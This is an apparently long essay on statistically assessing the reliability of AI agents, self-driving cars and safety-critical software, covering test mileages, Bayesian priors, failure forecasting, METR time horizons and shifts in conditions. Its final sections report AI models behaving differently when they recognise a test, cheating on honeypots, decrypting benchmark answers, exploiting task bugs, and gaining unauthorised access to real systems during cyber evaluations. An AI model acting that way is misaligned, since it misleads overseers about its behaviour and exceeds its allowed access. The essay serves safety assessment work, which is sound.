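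| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

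The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, the 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and the 11 billion miles would take about 500 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as 5% fewer deaths than human drivers cause, would take 215 billion miles.

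Some of these times depend on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But putting that many cars on public roads is no longer a test before release.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the smallest mileage RAND gives for deaths. If nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in 2013. But Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not establish that nobody died. The other mileages in RAND's column are in the billions, far more than Waymo has driven.

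The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study also found a large difference. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in the RAND table.

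The four assumptions still limit what these miles show. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison with human drivers. The miles also span years of changes to the service. Waymo gathered most of this evidence by running a taxi service, so no one had it when deciding whether to let the first driverless taxi carry passengers. Likewise, a year of safe use may be good evidence for an AI developer's safety claim, but it was not available before the release.

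### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

Besides testing a system, engineers judge its safety by how they designed it, what they proved about it and how well their earlier products worked. Zhao and colleagues reworked the RAND calculation to include this evidence as a starting level of confidence. Suppose the makers are 90% confident, before any road tests, that their car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. They then need 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start with only 10% confidence, they need 476 million.

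Prior evidence helps, but in this example even a strong belief reduces the testing needed by only a factor of four. The makers also have to justify the 90%. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined the main ways of doing so and found each too weak to support the most demanding claims.

A good development process is one source of prior confidence. Suppose a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met their reliability targets. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should give the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone has confirmed that the old ones met their targets. For the highest targets, confirming this would require the very long observation that the argument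 is meant to avoid.

In theory, redundancy can justify a much stronger claim. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, it should fail on only about three inputs in a trillion, provided the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

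Testing the versions together also cannot establish that they fail independently. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than the calculation suggested. A developer who adds a monitoring model to an agent and multiplies the two failure rates is also assuming independence. The monitor may still be worth having, but the developer has to measure its benefit on the agent's actual failures.

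A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody tested. But a proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) takes up Littlewood's idea of "possibly perfect" software and treats a proof as evidence about the probability that a program has no faults. If that probability is 99%, the chance that the program ever fails because of a fault is at most 1%, however long people use it. This approach suits a small program with an exact specification. It could apply to a filter that blocks an agent's payments above a set amount, but hardly to the agent itself, since nobody can specify correct behaviour for everything people will ask of it.

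A developer can also build trust by making small changes to a product with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini accept this where the parts interact in simple ways that engineers understand, because the engineers can then show that improving a part improves the whole. Combining all these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but they do not judge the gain to be dramatic. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case for claims of one failure in a billion, where the gap is several orders of magnitude. For more modest claims, prior evidence can make an otherwise impossible test feasible.

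The simple calculation is useful even to people who reject its assumptions. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, who helped rework the RAND study, defends the calculation as a best case. A claim is too optimistic if the evidence would not support it even if every assumption were true.

When the evidence falls short, a developer can change the design so that the system doesn't have to be as reliable. Bishop and colleagues describe this happening at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the weaker claim based on the production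 process and extensive analysis of the program. Realistic tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence only after the reactor had been licensed. The agent's developer could likewise require a person to approve every large payment, and would then need a much weaker claim about how often the agent gets payments wrong.

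## Projecting from tests to more use and longer use

The rule of three puts a limit on the agent's failure rate. A developer deciding on a release also needs to know how likely it is that the next stretch of use will pass without any serious failure. Suppose a system has run for a time t without failing, and call its unknown failure rate per hour λ. An observer with no opinion about λ can treat every value as equally likely before the test, which statisticians call a flat prior. At a rate of λ, the chance of a clean run of length t is e^(−λt), so after the run the observer weights each rate by e^(−λt). The chance of surviving for a further time s is the average of e^(−λs) under those weights. Integrating over all rates from zero upwards gives

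[∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ] / [∫ e^(−λt) dλ] = [1/(t+s)] / [1/t] = t/(t+s)

The formula gives an even chance of running cleanly for as long again, as Littlewood and Strigini described, and a 1/11 chance of running cleanly for another ten times as long. To be 99% sure that the next week will be clean, the observer must have seen 99 clean weeks. The formula works almost unchanged for tasks. After 3,000 clean tasks, the agent has an even chance of completing 3,000 more without a serious failure, and about 3 chances in a million of completing a billion more.

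These odds are harsh partly because the flat prior gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the failure rate per task is below 1 in 1,000, and most developers have some reason to expect better of their product. But a more optimistic prior can assume the conclusion. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that people who have to state a complete prior end up adding assumptions they cannot justify, and that these assumptions can decide the result when the data contain few or no failures. They ask assessors only for beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, and then find the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

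Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for future clean runs. Suppose all the agent's developer can defend is 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 clean tasks, their formula gives at least a 92% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, compared with 50% from the flat prior. For the next billion tasks, the guaranteed minimum chance of no failures is practically zero, because a rate just under 1 in 100,000 would produce nearly 10,000 failures. Salako and Muhammad add that a prior that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another, so a reviewer cannot reuse it for a different claim.

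### Building confidence in stages

Aircraft makers face a larger gap. An airliner's software should cause no catastrophic failure over the lifetime of all aircraft of its type, which can mean 100 million to a billion flights, and the maker may have about 1,000 test flights as evidence. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how certification can work despite this gap.

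It builds on the idea of "possibly perfect" software. Let q be the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause such a failure, in which case every flight is clean. If the software does have a fault, it fails on each flight with some probability p. The chance of n more clean flights after r clean ones is then

[q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^(n+r)] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^r]

The numerator is the chance of n + r clean flights in a row, and the denominator is the chance that the first r are clean. Nobody knows p, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer. That value is in the middle, because a high p would probably have caused a failure in the first r flights, and a low p would probably not cause one in the next n. Take q = 0.9 and r = 1,000. For 1,000 more flights, the worst p is about 1 in 1,400, and the chance that they are all clean is 97.4%. For 10,000 more,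 the worst p is about 1 in 4,000, and the chance is 92.7%. The chance never falls below 90%, however many flights are added, because q, the chance that there is no fault, is 90%.

For large numbers of flights, the answer depends only on q and on how big the next stage is compared with the clean record so far.

| Probability of no relevant fault (q) | Next stage a tenth of the record | Next stage equal to the record | Next stage ten times the record | Lower limit for any length |
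|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

Regulators therefore initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole life of the fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the flights add to the evidence and support another six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They present it as a theory of why certification succeeds, not as a calculation regulators perform, and they propose asking certifiers whether it is plausible. Values of q would have to come from the work done to assure the software. The aviation standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list.

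Early passengers take a risk, and their flights supply the evidence that later passengers rely on. With q = 0.9, the worst-case chance of at least one catastrophic failure in the first 1,000 flights after testing is 2.6%. If the airline doubles the total number of flights at every stage, the worst case stays at 2.6% per stage, although the risk over all stages cannot exceed 10%. If it increases the total by a tenth at every stage instead, the worst case falls to 0.4% per stage. A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault and q drops to zero.

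An AI developer can copy the stages more easily than the argument. Like a proof, the argument suits a payment filter better than the agent itself, because nobody could defend a high q for the agent, and without one there is no useful lower limit. For the agent, stages mainly help by limiting the damage. Going from 3,000 tasks to a billion takes about 18 doublings, and a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 tasks would most likely appear within the first few, while there were still few users to harm. This only works if someone notices the failure before the next stage begins. If the agent leaves a security hole in customers' code and nobody finds it for six months, a developer that doubles use every fortnight will have gone through a dozen more stages.

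### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The methods so far treat all passed tests alike, but a model that refuses a dangerous request may have been very close to answering it. Jones and colleagues measure how close by finding each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They can put the same query to the model many times and count how often the behaviour appears. When the behaviour is one exact answer, they can instead calculate its probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

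Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, implies that the highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the far tail is a straight line on a suitable scale:

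log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 produces it one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the Gumbel tail is straight, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third of its remaining size, so the worst query in 10,000 should produce the behaviour about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A test of 1,000 queries, each tried once, would most likely not have shown the behaviour.

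In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then made forecasts from small samples of queries and checked them against larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the misuse settings in which they forecast the risk from the worst query, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk at 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

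The average error over all those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A developer who treated a single forecast as a safety limit would still be falsely reassured about one time in three.

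Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any response that contained a key piece of information. In some cases, no test query had more than a 50% chance of drawing out that information, but a later query did. The forecasts predicted this three times out of four. To study power-seeking and similar behaviour, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.05 on average. However, the researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

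These projections assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals, as real ones can. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only a little more extrapolation on the graph. They may be right, but nobody has checked the line that far out, and it is fitted to only ten points.

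The method is also hard to apply to the agent in practice. Running each of 3,000 tasks 100 times takes 300,000 runs, and if none fails, every measured probability is zero and there is no line to fit. When fewer than ten queries produced the behaviour in 100 tries, Jones and colleagues raised the number of tries to 500. The method suits behaviour that is rare but measurable in the worst queries, so a reviewer should ask to see the ten points used to fit the line.

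### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Projecting to more use is different from projecting to longer use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake in the second hour can ruin the work done in the tenth.

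METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Agents usually take several times less. METR has an agent attempt over a hundred software tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve of the success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

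Horizons have since grown past what the tasks can measure well. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally, because few of the tasks are that long and the human completion times for many of the long ones are guesses. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

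Errors in the human completion times and the way cheating is scored can also change a measured horizon substantially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model had exploited a bug or broken the task's rules.

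Horizons are based on whether an agent finishes tasks, so they don't measure harm. An agent can fail a task without causing harm, or do something dangerous while completing one.

### The constant-hazard model

Few people would hand an agent work that it gets wrong half the time, so a developer may want to know the horizon at 99%. METR does not report one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to calculate it. Ord's model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent which has made no fatal mistake so far has the same chance of making one in the next minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon T is its half-life:

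chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. One possible explanation for this pattern is that a long task is a chain of small ones, all of which must go right, and that agents recover badly from mistakes. Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison with other curves.

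That comparison counted against the constant-hazard model. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after seeing an analysis that used a Weibull curve. This curve adds a number, k, that describes how the hazard changes. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a k below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model tested had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull.

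The three curves give similar results near 50% success but very different ones near 99%. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The log-logistic column assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, a ratio in the middle of METR's original range.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
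| 80% | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 13 min |
| 90% | 1 h 13 min | 37 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 min | 2 min 19 s | 25 s |
| 99.9% | 42 s | 9 s | half a second |

The highest estimate is about twice the lowest at 80%, but 17 times the lowest at 99%. The half-second estimate in the bottom corner suggests that the curve no longer describes anything real. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are probably shorter than the constant-hazard model implied and are "deeply uncertain". Seven minutes is therefore better read as an optimistic guess than as a cautious limit.

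For an inability claim, the error is in the opposite direction. Someone misusing a model may need it to succeed only once in ten tries. With the same 50% horizon of eight hours, the 10% horizon is about 27 hours under the constant-hazard model and about 59 hours under the Weibull curve.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt any smooth curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, task difficulty for an AI hardly changed as the time a human would need rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent with an eight-hour horizon should fail on about 4% of 30-minute tasks and only 0.3% of two-minute ones. But if the two are about equally hard, shortening tasks within that range will not make the agent much more reliable.

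### Whether agents become more or less reliable during a task

A falling hazard on the horizon curve does not establish that an agent that has survived the first hour of a long job is safer in the second. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5% per minute. At longer lengths nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the average falls towards 1%, even though the hazard of each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull fit with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

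A model's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed on another third. A 50% success rate therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance on each task, and rerunning a failed task will often not help.

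Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, and long tasks are otherwise like short ones, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the pair succeeds more often, the hazard is rising. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models showed signs of a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did, so the question remains open.

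The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 chains eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Squaring the short-task success rate, as in the constant-hazard model, predicts that about 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right, but only 72% got even the first 24 right.

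Three further experiments gave the same result, including one with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, where the gap was about 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The experiments tested small models on arithmetic, not agents on office work, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere. But they show that a developer cannot safely work out how reliably a model will do a long task from tests of the task's parts.

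In one of Zhao's variations, Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct answer to step 24, and its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. An agent's developer could similarly divide a long job into sections and have someone check the result of each before the next begins. The developer would then have to show that the checks catch mistakes, but it could test the sections at the length customers will use. For jobs that it cannot divide, the developer can record whether each test run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, which gives a reviewer direct evidence of where failures begin.

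## Projecting from test conditions to real conditions

A failure rate is an average over the tasks the testers chose. If an agent fails more often on some kinds of task than others, its overall failure rate changes when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same.

### How a different mix of uses changes the failure rate

Suppose the agent's developer runs a larger test of 50,000 tasks and counts every failure, not only the serious ones. As before, one test task in fifty involves a payment, while one real task in five does.

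| Kind of task | Failures in the test | Failure rate | Share of test tasks | Share of real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Everything else | 49 of 49,000 | 0.1% | 98% | 80% |

To find the overall rate for either mix, multiply each kind's failure rate by its share and add the results:

test: (0.02 × 2%) + (0.98 × 0.1%) = 0.138%

real use: (0.20 × 2%) + (0.80 × 0.1%) = 0.48%

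The agent would fail about three and a half times as often in real use as in the test. Over a billion tasks, that means 4.8 million failures instead of 1.4 million. Even if the developer halved both failure rates before release, the agent would still fail more often in use (0.24%) than it originally did in the test (0.14%).

To make this correction, the developer needs to know what users do, which it can learn from a beta test but can only guess beforehand. It also needs enough tests of each kind. Twenty failures in 1,000 payments are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the overall failure rate in real use between about 0.3% and 0.7%. The same 50,000 tests would have given a more precise estimate if about half of them had been payments.

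Reweighting can't help with tasks that the test left out. If one real task in a hundred is of a kind the testers never tried, the agent might fail every task of that kind, so the testers can't conclude that its overall failure rate is below 1 in 100. Tasks of the same kind can also differ in ways the test missed. For example, the test payments might all have been small domestic bills, while customers also send money abroad. Splitting payments into two kinds would solve this, but only if the testers notice the difference.

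Sometimes the difference between test and real conditions is obvious, but the developer still can't correct for it. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the campaign's targets were simulated people, and the test had probably become so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, which seems right, because nobody knows how well success at persuading simulated people predicts success at persuading real ones.

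### Reusing evidence from an earlier setting

A developer that moves a system to a new setting usually has a record from the old one. Assessors tend to count that record in full or discard it, but *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to count part of it. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the frequency of rain, darkness, glare and heavy traffic changes. The paper therefore defines a season by how often each driving scenario occurs, since a list of possible scenarios could be the same all year.

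The assessor has to defend three beliefs before using the method. With the figures from the example, they are:

- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 winter scenario in 10,000;
- 80% confidence that it fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 10,000;
- 90% confidence that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

The assessor might base the last belief on weather and traffic data. In the example, hazardous scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The method then searches for the least favourable prior that fits all three beliefs. It uses that prior to calculate the lowest confidence the assessor could have that the car fails in no more than 1 summer scenario in 1,000.

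With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put this confidence at 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, but by then it has almost reached its limit. That limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs and on the claim, and more winter driving cannot raise it. The assessor has allowed a 10% chance that the car is more likely to fail in summer, and if that is so, even a perfect winter record is weak evidence about summer. The researchers estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios reduce the number of summer scenarios the car's makers need by only about 120.

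The exact percentages appear to be somewhat too high. An assessor could hold the stated beliefs by giving an 80% chance to a summer failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance to one just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios, this assessor would be only about 83% confident, below the supposed minimum of 84.4%. The argument for a ceiling does not depend on these figures.

The belief that the new setting is no worse matters most, and several industries already rely on a similar belief. Transport engineers ask whether a changed system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a test of "substantial equivalence". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such rules do not specify how much the belief should affect a safety claim.

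For the agent, this belief would often be false. Beta testers are volunteers, while the users of a public release include people who will try to misuse the product. The belief is easier to defend in the opposite direction, for instance when an agent with a good public record goes to work in one company's office with fewer permissions. The framework also assumes that the system has not changed.

### Failure records that leave out the kind of failure

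A developer can reweight or reuse a record only if it contains enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that give the number of failures but not their type. It considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed record might list two false alarms and two missed dangers in 50,000 decisions, where a coarse one would list four failures.

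In the main scenario, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 decision in 9 billion, and must then reach 95% confidence in a chosen limit on the failure rate. Coarse and detailed records lead to the same conclusion until the monitor fails, but to different conclusions after a single failure. If that failure comes after about 900 billion clean decisions, an assessor with the detailed record needs roughly 10 trillion more clean decisions to get back to 95%. With the coarse record, about a thousandth as many appear to be enough.

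Both calculations use the least favourable prior, but one is still too optimistic because the coarse record leaves out relevant evidence. The method guarantees the lowest confidence compatible with the evidence the assessor enters, not with evidence that was left out. Suppose a monitor that meets its target might occasionally raise a false alarm but would almost never miss a danger. A missed danger is then strong evidence that a monitor does not meet its target, but an assessor who knows only that "one failure" occurred can't draw that conclusion. If the assessor cannot rule out that a monitor that meets its target never misses a danger, one missed danger reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores it.

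When an assessor doesn't know what kind each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination and keeping the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

The reliability targets in this study are illustrative, and no AI agent will have a record of 900 billion decisions soon. But the count of 69 failures in the agent's larger test has the same defect. Asking an unnecessary question and paying a bill twice both count as failures, so a reviewer who sees only the total cannot tell whether any of them were dangerous.

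Even a detailed record can be wrong about whether a failure occurred or what kind it was. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the assessor cannot tell from the log whether there would have been a crash otherwise. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened, usually by simulation, and Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in that reconstruction. The same problem arises when a monitor blocks one of the agent's payments.

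They also examine what happens if the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent. As the clean record grows, the guaranteed confidence rises for a while and then falls towards zero. As with correlated software tests, a long clean run may only reflect easy conditions.

### Two measures of evaluation awareness

These methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use under the same conditions. This is a safe assumption for a brake or a payment filter. But an AI model may recognise the test and act differently because of it, so even a test with exactly the right mix of tasks can give the wrong rate.

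Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and the model's system card gives one measure of how common evaluation awareness has become. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and an investigator reviewed each transcript with interpretability tools, which give readings of a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. In Mythos 5.2's audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

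The second figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a test by the institute, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

AISI's figure includes every case in which the model considered the possibility, even if its behaviour did not change, while Anthropic's includes only transcripts in which awareness appears to have influenced a choice. The organisations also ran different tests. So the figures do not conflict, and they do not show that awareness is twice as common or twice as harmful in AISI's test.

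Neither figure measures how far the test results are from ordinary behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does elsewhere, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes the character the company wants its models to have.

The main criticism in cheema's post is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. This seems fair, since the card reports that awareness influenced something in 43% of transcripts but not whether it made the model more careful or more reckless. The post also says that the card is confusingly worded about how common awareness is and that its disclosure is incomplete, but credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness and with admitting that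 awareness lowers confidence.

A reviewer who has no estimate of the effect can still calculate its worst case. If awareness prevented every failure in the runs it affected, those runs provide no evidence about ordinary use. If they were 43% of the agent's original 3,000 clean tasks, 1,710 informative runs remain, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1 failure in 570 tasks instead of 1 in 1,000. If they were 96%, only 120 remain and the limit is 1 in 40. The second case is very pessimistic, since considering the possibility of a test is much weaker than acting on it. But the range is wide enough that a developer should measure the effect.

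### What awareness does to a model's behaviour

One outside attempt to measure it found a large effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's general-release model, cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A developer whose tests were recognisable as tests could have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of nearly five.

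The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The figures cover one environment and one added line, which the author picked as the most "telling" of the changes tried in an earlier post. But another of peralice's results points the same way. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of a larger set of honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

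Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there appear to be no real consequences. The researchers located the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models, then increased or decreased it and observed the models' behaviour. Another version of the study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that the effect on safety behaviour was significant and differed from model to model. A reviewer therefore can't apply a correction measured on one model to another.

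Tests of ability are vulnerable too. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score earned this way does not measure how well the model finds obscure information on the web, which is what BrowseComp is meant to test.

A model's written reasoning will not always reveal that it has recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability tools detected a Mythos model doing this without mentioning it. The same post reports that METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals, because honeypots provide less information when a model can tell they are artificial.

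### The 2026 cyber-test incidents

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of a test. The four incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by one partner of Anthropic. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anyone who read the test plan would have concluded that the models could affect only simulated systems.

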